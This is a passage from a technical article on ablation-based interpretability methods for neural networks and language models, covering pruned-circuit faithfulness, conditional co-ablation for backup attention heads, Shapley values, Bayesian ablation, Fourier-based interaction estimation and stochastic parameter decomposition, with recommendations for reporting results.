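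This objective doesn't require the deleted nodes to be irrelevant. If the target output is 5, an optimiser can keep the unit in the cancelling pair that adds 5 and delete the other. The result is a one-unit circuit for a behaviour that the intact network doesn't have. A real model has thousands of nodes with small effects in both directions, so the optimiser can search for a combination of deletions whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. The three-connection IOI circuit that Chen and colleagues found may be an example, since it relies on a head that pushes the intact model away from the right answer.

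Backward elimination can also profit from removing opposition, but an optimiser that sets all the switches jointly has far more freedom to do so.

Gao and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that average values can push a model into unnatural states, but argue that this should damage performance much more often than it improves it. That is plausible for random deletions, but less reassuring when an optimiser selects the deletions, because it can favour the exceptions. They also removed each circuit from the otherwise intact model and found that performance collapsed. This is good evidence that the model needs those nodes, and it counts against a complete spare mechanism elsewhere. It doesn't establish that the nodes do the same thing in the pruned network as they did in the original.

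### A nonsense task and 100 random seeds

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests the pruning method directly. Its author trained two-layer weight-sparse models on short stories and largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. One task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The author then created a nonsense version of the task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one.

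Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the nonsense task with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10. This difference suggests that circuit size depends somewhat on what the model learned, but without the control, a circuit of 30 nodes would have looked impressively small. Earlier work had found that similar methods could get good performance on vision tasks even from networks with random weights.

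Several nodes also changed their function after pruning. In one circuit, a node responded negatively to female names, but in the full model it responded positively to male names. In another, a node distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned network. In a circuit for the pronoun task, one head attended equally to every word, but in the full model it attended strongly to the name. The pruned version still worked because it kept only channels that were nearly inactive on other words. Inspecting this circuit would give a clear explanation of how it works, but would miss the attention step that the full model uses.

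The best evidence comes from prompts that the optimiser never saw. In a simplified IOI task, the model had to complete sentences like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" with a pronoun for the first person. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so two rules fitted it equally well:

- choose the pronoun that matches the first name
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

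The two rules give different answers on sentences with two men or two women. The full model completed 81% of these correctly, so it was mostly using the first rule. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports 100 pruning runs that differed only in their random starting values and the order of the data. Of these, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the new sentences, so they were using the second rule even though the full model mostly used the first.

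Normalisation can produce such circuits. Pruning reduces the norm of the residual stream, so rescaling amplifies whatever the remaining nodes write, and a few nodes can replace many. When the author held the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. The larger circuits answered better on the new sentences in one model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

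A significant limitation of the critique is that it replaced deleted nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. The post used zeros because they gave smaller circuits, but acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. The experiments therefore show that this kind of pruning can create a spurious mechanism, but not how many of the original 20 circuits are wrong or whether weight-sparse training itself is useful.

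A commenter under the post refers to "our experiments" and appears to be from the original team. The commenter praises the evidence that nodes and attention patterns change after pruning, but disagrees about replacement values, because the team generally found that averages gave smaller circuits than zeros did. The original paper had also acknowledged that its circuits fail a stricter test, in which any deleted node may take any value it had in training. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses activations from a corrupted prompt instead, because zeros and averages can produce circuits that reflect compensation. Another commenter suggests letting an adversary choose which deleted nodes to switch back on.

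Pruning for a small circuit can also hide duplication that the researchers know about. In a task that involved counting nested brackets, Gao and colleagues found two attention layers writing nearly the same signal to one channel of the residual stream. They checked that a rescaled copy of the first layer's signal could replace most of the second's, then deleted the second and enlarged the first to compensate, as in the two-weight example. They explain this step openly, and it makes the circuit easier to read, but the diagram shows only one of the model's two contributors.

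### When a low score justifies removal

A low single effect justifies removing that one component from the otherwise intact model. It justifies removing a group only if the interactions are small or the scores are very low. For the quadratic loss, there is a limit on how far the joint cost can exceed the single costs. If component i costs cᵢ to remove alone, the joint cost C satisfies

√C ≤ √c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₖ

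because H has no negative curvature at a minimum. For the two correlated weights, the limit is 2.0 and the actual cost is 1.9. For k weights with the same cost c, the limit is k²c. A hundred weights that cost 0.0001 each might therefore cost as little as 0.01 if they were unrelated, or as much as 1 if they were perfectly correlated. Ten of them could never cost more than 0.01.

The guarantee no longer holds when the quadratic approximation fails. The damage from removing either member of the duplicate pair alone is 0, so the limit for the pair is also 0, but the damage from removing both is 8. The sorting models Ye studied had a milder form of the same problem. For large components, the safe procedure is to remove the whole group and measure the result. Where that takes too many runs, the results from Su and colleagues suggest that adding the scores of non-critical layers is reasonable if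 the layers are more than about ten layers apart.

The score must also reflect what the model is for. Su and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B, choosing layers by their effect on the perplexity of Wikipedia text. Accuracy on MMLU, a four-option test of general knowledge, fell from 68.4% to 27.0%, close to guessing. When they chose layers by their effect on MMLU questions instead, a model of the same size scored 67.6%. The middle layers had little effect on perplexity but were essential for MMLU.

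Retraining makes the choice of which layers to remove matter less, at least for light pruning. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers and fine-tuned the rest, even removing layers at random gave competitive results. With half the layers gone, their accuracy-based choice kept 42.2% of the possible margin above guessing, compared with 20.5% for random removal. Hassibi and Stork had called it wishful thinking to expect retraining to correct many bad deletions, but their nine-weight network had no spare capacity, while large models often have plenty. Fine-tuning can also change the remaining layers so that they take over what the deleted ones did, so recovery doesn't show that the deleted layers contributed nothing.

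## Experimental designs that reveal hidden causes

Ablating a component in the intact network measures its effect in only one setting, but the effects of masked components appear in other settings. Several experimental designs therefore test each component in more than one setting. They differ mainly in how they choose the settings.

The table compares how many runs each design needs for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. A run is one pass of the model over the whole set of prompts.

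| Design | Settings in which it tests each head | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | All other heads intact | 145 |
| Conditional co-ablation | All other heads intact, then three chosen heads removed | 284 |
| Random subsets (8n log₂ n of them, for n heads) | About half of the other heads removed | About 8,300 |
| All pairs | All other heads intact, then each other head removed in turn | 10,441 |
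| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | Random sets of every size removed | About 143,000 |
| Every combination | Every possible set removed | About 2 × 10⁴³ |

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find backups. The researcher chooses a set S, such as the three name movers in the IOI circuit, and measures how much the effect of every other component grows once S has gone:

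score(u) = E(u | S) − E(u)

E(u) is the size of the effect of ablating component u in the intact model, and E(u | S) is the size of its further effect after S has been ablated. The size of an effect is the variance of the changes in all tokens' logits, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Computing it doesn't require knowing the right answer. If ablating a component changes the logits in the same way in both settings, its score is exactly zero, which would not be true with KL divergence.

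Each of the 141 remaining heads needs one run in each setting, and two more runs supply the outputs to compare against. With 48 prompts on one graphics card, scoring took about 6 seconds for GPT-2 small and 6 minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B.

Gong and colleagues also prove that many methods that use only the intact model cannot find a fully dormant backup. Consider a network whose output is

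q + (1 − q) × b

where q is 1 if the main component is present and 0 if it has gone, and b is the backup's activation, normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1, but nothing reads it. In the intact network q is 1, so b is multiplied by zero. Ablating b changes nothing and the gradient for b is 0, and the same is true of n. Any score that depends only on a component's activation, gradient and single effect must therefore give b and n the same value. Once the main component has gone, the output equals b, so ablating b removes the whole output, while ablating n still does nothing.

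On the IOI task, they tested whether the scores could distinguish the eight documented backups from the other 133 heads. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best intact-model method, a refined form of attribution patching, reached 0.665. For rankings based on ablation, the table gives averages over four sets of prompts.

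| Heads ranked by | ROC-AUC | Backups in the top eight |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in the intact model | 0.603 | 0 |
| Effect after the name movers have gone | 0.758 | 1 |
| Growth between the two (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 | 4 |
| Ratio of the second effect to the first | 0.984 | 5.75 |

Comparing the effects between the two settings matters more than measuring them exactly in either one. Estimating the effects with gradients in both settings and taking the difference gave an AUC of 0.938.

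Even at 0.941, about eight other heads rank above a typical backup, and some of these may be undocumented backups. In the freezing experiment, holding the eight top-ranked heads at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, while holding the eight documented backups lowered it by 0.57.

To check that the ranking depended on removing the name movers in particular, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and change in output. Using these sets as S gave an average AUC of only 0.40.

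They then added the eight top-ranked heads to a circuit that lacked the backups. They measured the circuit's incompleteness as the gap between how much the full model and the circuit each lose when the name movers are removed. The gap fell from 0.47 to 0.24, whereas adding random heads left it at 0.50. This is fairly weak evidence that the circuit now contains the right heads, because adding the top eight heads ranked by their effect after the removal reduced the gap further, to 0.18, though only one of them was a documented backup.

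The results from other models are also mixed. In each of eight models, Gong and colleagues removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. This did more damage than removing the same four and ten random heads. But in three of the models, removing the four and ten heads chosen by ordinary single ablation did even more damage.

### What conditional co-ablation misses

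The researcher has to supply the first set, S. An incomplete set can be enough, since a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94 on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. But exact duplicates offer no starting point. If there are three copies, S must contain two of them before the effect of the third grows.

The design also scores units by how much their effects grow, but some masked effects shrink. In the floor example, with unit a as the first set, the effect of b falls from 4 to 0. Its score is therefore negative, which ranks it below an idle unit with a score of 0. A researcher who reads only the top of the list would miss b, so large negative scores are worth reporting too.

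A component whose effect changes sign can also get a low score. When the name movers were ablated, the effect of negative name mover 10.7 changed more than that of any documented backup. But it went from strongly opposing the correct answer to weakly supporting it, so a score based on the logit difference would be negative.

The proof also does not rule out methods that use other evidence from the intact model. The documented IOI backup heads attend to the right name even while they contribute little, and ranking heads by this attention alone identifies them with an AUC of 0.96. But this ranking requires a researcher to know already that the backups copy names.

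### Shapley values

Shapley values need no starting set. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced them in the 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. To apply them to a network, a researcher removes the components one at a time in some order, records what each removal costs, and averages each component's cost over all possible orders:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

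where P is the set of components removed before i. The floor example has six possible orders.

| Order of removal | Cost of a | Cost of b | Cost of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| c, a, b | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| b, c, a | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| c, b, a | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **6** | **2** | **2** |

In the duplicate pair, removing whichever unit comes first has an effect of 0, and then removing the other has an effect of 8. Averaged over both orders, each unit has a Shapley value of 4, so neither appears idle any more.

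*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines. The components' values add up to the joint effect of removing them all together, interchangeable components get equal values, a component that never changes anything gets 0, and a component's value for the sum of two metrics is the sum of its values for each metric.

A component's Shapley value also equals its single effect plus an equal share of every interaction that includes it:

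φ(i) = Σ over T containing i of I(T)/|T|

For unit b of the floor example, this gives 4 − 4/2 = 2. Dividing interactions this way reveals hidden components, but it also makes very different networks look the same.

| Network | Single effects | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Floor example | 10, 4, 4 | 6, 2, 2 |
| Ceiling example | 2, 0, 0 | 6, 2, 2 |
| Duplicate pair | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |
| AND gate with an output of 8 | 8, 8 | 4, 4 |
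| Two units that add 4 each | 4, 4 | 4, 4 |
| Counterweight | 0, −5 | 2.5, −2.5 |

If a researcher reports only that two units each have a value of 4, readers can't tell whether removing one unit would leave the output unchanged, halve it or eliminate it. Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual values cannot reveal redundancy and recommend analysing pairs of units as well.

Thresholds also remain a problem, because they can exclude every member of a group that matters collectively. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* gives the example of an orchestra's string section. Each player has a fairly small Shapley value because the others can cover for a missing player, but the section's total may be large. Likewise, if any one of 100 interchangeable units can supply the full output of 8, each has a Shapley value of 0.08, and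 a threshold of 0.1 would exclude them all.

### Shapley values in lesion studies and large models

Neuroscientists used Shapley values on lesion data well before anyone applied them to language models. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats the intact elements in each experiment as a coalition and the system's performance as the coalition's value. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies the method to 150 brain areas. In stroke patients, the injuries determine which combinations of damaged areas a researcher can study.

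Fakhar and Hilgetag used Shapley values on their Space Invaders network, where neuron 0 had looked almost idle when they removed it alone. Across 1,000 random orderings of the neurons, it had the largest Shapley value. When they repeated the analysis on connections, most of its importance came from its connection to itself. Removing neuron 0 therefore hurts performance little in the intact network but a lot, on average, when other neurons are missing. Single lesions also identified neurons 4 and −5 as harmful, while Shapley values identified neuron −4.

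Computing time rises quickly with model size. Dixit and colleagues estimated Shapley values for the 256 experts of Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model, by sampling 1,000 orderings of the experts. This took just under nine days on one high-end graphics card, even after they had compressed the model to speed it up.

Removing one expert in an early layer lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in that layer made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues take this as a sign of redundant experts, but the seven may instead contribute little to these tasks.

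They also ranked the experts by their Shapley values for arithmetic and tested the ranking on school mathematics problems, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts lowered accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-ranked expert, so components with low values can still matter as a group.

### Averaging over damaged networks

The main objection to Shapley values is that most of the networks in the average are badly damaged. When components are removed in random order, the number already missing before component i is removed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to n − 1. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the effect of removing a head from the intact model gets a weight of only 1/144, and half the weight goes to effects in models already missing at least 72 heads. Such a model may no longer do anything resembling the task, so a change in its score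 may reveal little about how the intact model works.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), the best-known application of Shapley values to the components of image classifiers, estimated values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, replacing each removed filter's output with its mean. Once accuracy fell below a threshold, it treated the network as no longer working and recorded no further loss of accuracy for later removals. This shortcut reduced the computation nearly tenfold, which suggests that most removals in a typical order came after the network had stopped working.

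Recording zeros for a dead network keeps its erratic behaviour out of the average. But the values then come almost entirely from the early removals, so a filter that matters only after many others have been removed gets almost no credit. The method therefore detects a filter with one duplicate much more easily than one with fifty.

Ghorbani and Zou saved more time by concentrating their sampling on filters that might belong in the top 100. On a smaller classifier, this reduced the number of samples per filter from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters. In Inception-v3, removing the ten filters with the highest values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. The ranking therefore finds filters that the network's accuracy depends on. This test can't show whether the ranking also finds redundant filters,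 because removing one does little damage while its substitutes remain.

A researcher can avoid most of the damage by computing Shapley values within a suspected group and leaving the rest of the network intact. The IOI circuit's three name movers and eight backups have 2,048 combinations, few enough to test them all, and no test would remove more than eleven heads. However, this method would not reveal a duplicate outside the group.

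### Working backwards from success

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, ask which units tend to appear in the combinations of units that let a network succeed. They give each combination m a weight of p(m)/(1 − p(m)), where p(m) is the network's accuracy with that combination present, and divide by the sum of all the weights to get a probability. They chose this formula because it separates good combinations from bad ones more sharply than accuracy does. A combination with 95% accuracy gets 19 times the weight of one with 50%.

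A unit the task needs is present in nearly all successful combinations, a harmful unit is absent from nearly all, and an idle unit is present in half. Nam and colleagues define a unit's importance as 1 − H, where H is the entropy, in bits, of whether the unit is present. Importance is close to 1 for needed and harmful units and 0 for idle ones.

Nam and colleagues also compare the entropy of the whole combination with the sum of the entropies of the individual units. The two are equal if the units matter independently, so any shortfall measures how much the units depend on one another. In ten small networks trained to predict the features of 350 animals, the average shortfall was 4.62%. They conclude that the units work largely independently.

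A small shortfall is weaker evidence for independence than it seems. Suppose a network succeeds whenever at least one of two duplicates is present. Three of the four combinations succeed, and each duplicate is present in two of those three, which gives it an importance of 0.08. This is low but still distinguishes a duplicate from an idle unit. The entropy of the whole combination is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, which is 14% less than the sum of the single entropies, 1.84 bits. Adding three idle units raises both totals by 3 bits and reduces the shortfall to 5%. A network whose only working parts are duplicates could therefore produce a figure close to the one Nam and colleagues found.

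The exact method tests every combination, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n units, although Nam and colleagues also offer an approximation for larger networks. Sampling combinations at random takes fewer runs, but in a large network nearly all combinations remove about half the units. With 144 heads, around 95% of combinations remove between 60 and 84. A researcher could instead remove each head with a probability of 5%, which would remove about seven at a time and do much less general damage. But only one run in 400 would remove both members of a duplicate pair.

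### Recovering interactions from random subsets

Random subsets can also reveal which groups interact. *SPEX* (2025) and its faster successor, which Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, describe, both assume that only a few interactions are large. If so, a researcher can estimate the large ones from far fewer runs than there are combinations. Both methods write the network's score f, with a set S of components present, as a sum over groups T:

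f(S) = Σ over T of (−1)^(|S ∩ T|) F(T)

The numbers F(T) are Fourier coefficients. For a single component, −2F({i}) is the average effect of removing it over all combinations of the others. In the duplicate pair this average is 4, because the other duplicate is missing in half the combinations. Ablating random subsets therefore gives a hidden duplicate a visible average effect. This works less well with many copies. With ten, the other nine are all missing in only one combination in 512, so the average effect is 0.016.

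SPEX uses these Fourier coefficients instead of the interactions I(T) partly because noise affects them less. Calculating I(T) for five components means adding and subtracting 32 measured scores, so independent random errors grow by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. Small errors in the scores remain small in the Fourier coefficients.

For 100 input features and interactions among up to five of them, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs. Butler and colleagues reduce this roughly tenfold in four steps:

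1. Run the model on random subsets of the components.
2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the model's score from the subset, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the trees, which needs no further runs of the model.
4. Keep the largest coefficients, typically about 200.

The saving depends on hierarchy, a pattern in which a large interaction comes with large interactions among its subsets. To test for this pattern, the researchers removed one member from each of the largest interactions. On a film-review task and an image-captioning task, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the largest interactions. These tests used words and image patches, so they are only indirect evidence about attention heads.

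Butler and colleagues report that the trees do worse when large interactions appear without smaller ones. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which each of three input features contributes ½ when both of the others are available, and nothing otherwise. Standard pairwise scores for this example are either 0 or ±¼, because they average over settings in which the feature contributes nothing. The paper proposes reporting three numbers for each feature instead of one, to separate what the feature contributes uniquely, redundantly and only in combination.

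Butler and colleagues also tested their method on attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using multiple-choice questions about US history. They zeroed random subsets of the 96 heads in three consecutive layers at a time, then used the results to choose which heads to keep. The model answered more questions correctly with these heads than with heads chosen by a linear model that ignored interactions, or with the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers, particularly interactions between heads in the same layer.

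The pruning results suggest that the estimated interactions help predict what happens when heads are missing. They don't show that every interaction reflects cooperation or duplication between heads, because multiple-choice accuracy has a floor near chance, which creates interactions of its own. The experiment also treated early, middle and late layers separately, so it could not have found a head in layer 2 that duplicates one in layer 15.

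### Stochastic and adversarial ablation

A researcher who ablates heads or neurons assumes that these are the right parts to count. Parameter decomposition tries to learn the parts instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) splits each weight matrix into a sum of very simple matrices, which can serve as the parts. The network should need as few of them as possible on any given input.

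Under their strict definition of "need", a part is unimportant on an input only if ablating it by any amount, along with any selection of the other unimportant parts, leaves the output unchanged. Every subset that contains all the important parts must therefore reproduce the output.

The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it at once, whereas the strict rule requires the output to stay the same when any subset of those outside components is ablated. In the cancelling pair, ablating both units leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit that omits both would pass the usual test. It would fail the strict rule because ablating either unit alone moves the output by 5, so both units count as important.

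Nobody can test every subset of thousands of parts, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample them during training:

1. A small network predicts an importance g, between 0 and 1, for each part on the current input.
2. The training program multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so it can shrink unimportant parts by any amount but must leave fully important ones alone.
3. Training adjusts the parts and the predictions to keep the output close to the original model's, with a penalty for high values of g.

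Random sampling can overlook harmful combinations. Suppose a network contains 100 cancelling pairs of units, where one unit in each pair adds 0.05 to the output and the other subtracts 0.05. Random multipliers on the units typically shift the output by only about 0.2, because most of the errors offset one another. Ablating just the 100 subtracting units shifts it by 5. To catch such cases, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues also use gradient ascent to find the most damaging multipliers, and train the parts to withstand them (*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, 2026).

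In the 2025 experiments, the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models. The 2026 version decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Parts in the attention layers usually spanned several heads, so treating each head as one component may divide some mechanisms in the wrong places.

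The original model's loss was 2.71. It rose to 2.84 under random ablation of the unimportant parts, and to 2.94 when only parts with some importance remained. Adversarial ablation did far more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful multipliers, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 25 after 160 steps.

The strict rule therefore holds only approximately, and 205 is not the number of parts that satisfy it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every adversarial ablation. They may be right, but the count then depends on how extensively the adversary can search.

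Even a decomposition that met the rule perfectly could leave out duplicates. If one duplicate counts as important, every subset that contains it gives the full output, so the other can count as unimportant. The penalty on g encourages this. In the small examples, the units that count as important under the rule are all three units in the floor example, only unit a in the ceiling example, one of the two duplicates, and both members of the cancelling pair.

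The method also uses computation differently, because it first requires training a decomposition of the whole model, with at least one altered run at every training step and more for each adversarial search. After training, the small network can predict which parts matter on a new input without further ablations.

### What to report

Each of these designs can miss some kind of hidden cause, so readers need enough detail to judge what a particular experiment could have missed. Besides the metric, the prompts and the replacement values, a report about a group of components should include:

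1. **Single effects.** Give the effect of every member, including negative ones.
2. **The joint effect.** Use a metric that still has room to fall after the whole group has gone.
3. **Conditional effects.** Give the effect of each member once the rest of the group has gone, and name any other set used as a condition.
4. **Both directions of patching.** Noise each member in a clean run and denoise it in a corrupted one, then do the same for the whole group.
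5. **Matched random controls.** Xu ablates the same number of other heads in the same layers, and also ablates every head in those layers to show the largest effect available there. When the random effect is large or surprising, Xu recommends at least five random draws. A claim about conditional effects also needs a control for the set removed first, such as the matched sets of three heads that Gong and colleagues used.
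6. **The count being claimed.** State whether it refers to components that are necessary alone, necessary together, sufficient or contributing, and give the threshold.

This is practical for most circuits. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the noising tests take 53 runs and the denoising tests take 27. Five random controls and two reference runs bring the total to 87.

Single and conditional effects together can distinguish networks that have the same Shapley values, such as the floor and ceiling examples, but they can still miss causes. In the earlier example, where the output is 8 if at least two of three units are active, every single effect is 0. Every conditional effect is also 0, because the output is already 0 once the other two units are ablated. Only the joint effect of 8 shows that these measurements have missed a cause. Ablating the units in pairs or calculating their Shapley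 values, which are 8/3 each, would then identify all three.
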